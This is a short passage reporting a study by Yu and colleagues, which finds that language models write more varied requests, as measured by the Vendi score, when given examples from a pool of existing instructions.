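Yu and colleagues found a similar effect when models wrote requests without any training. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. Without examples, the most varied of the four models they tested, DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0 on 1,000 requests. Providing examples from a pool of 175 existing instructions raised the score to as much as 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0.
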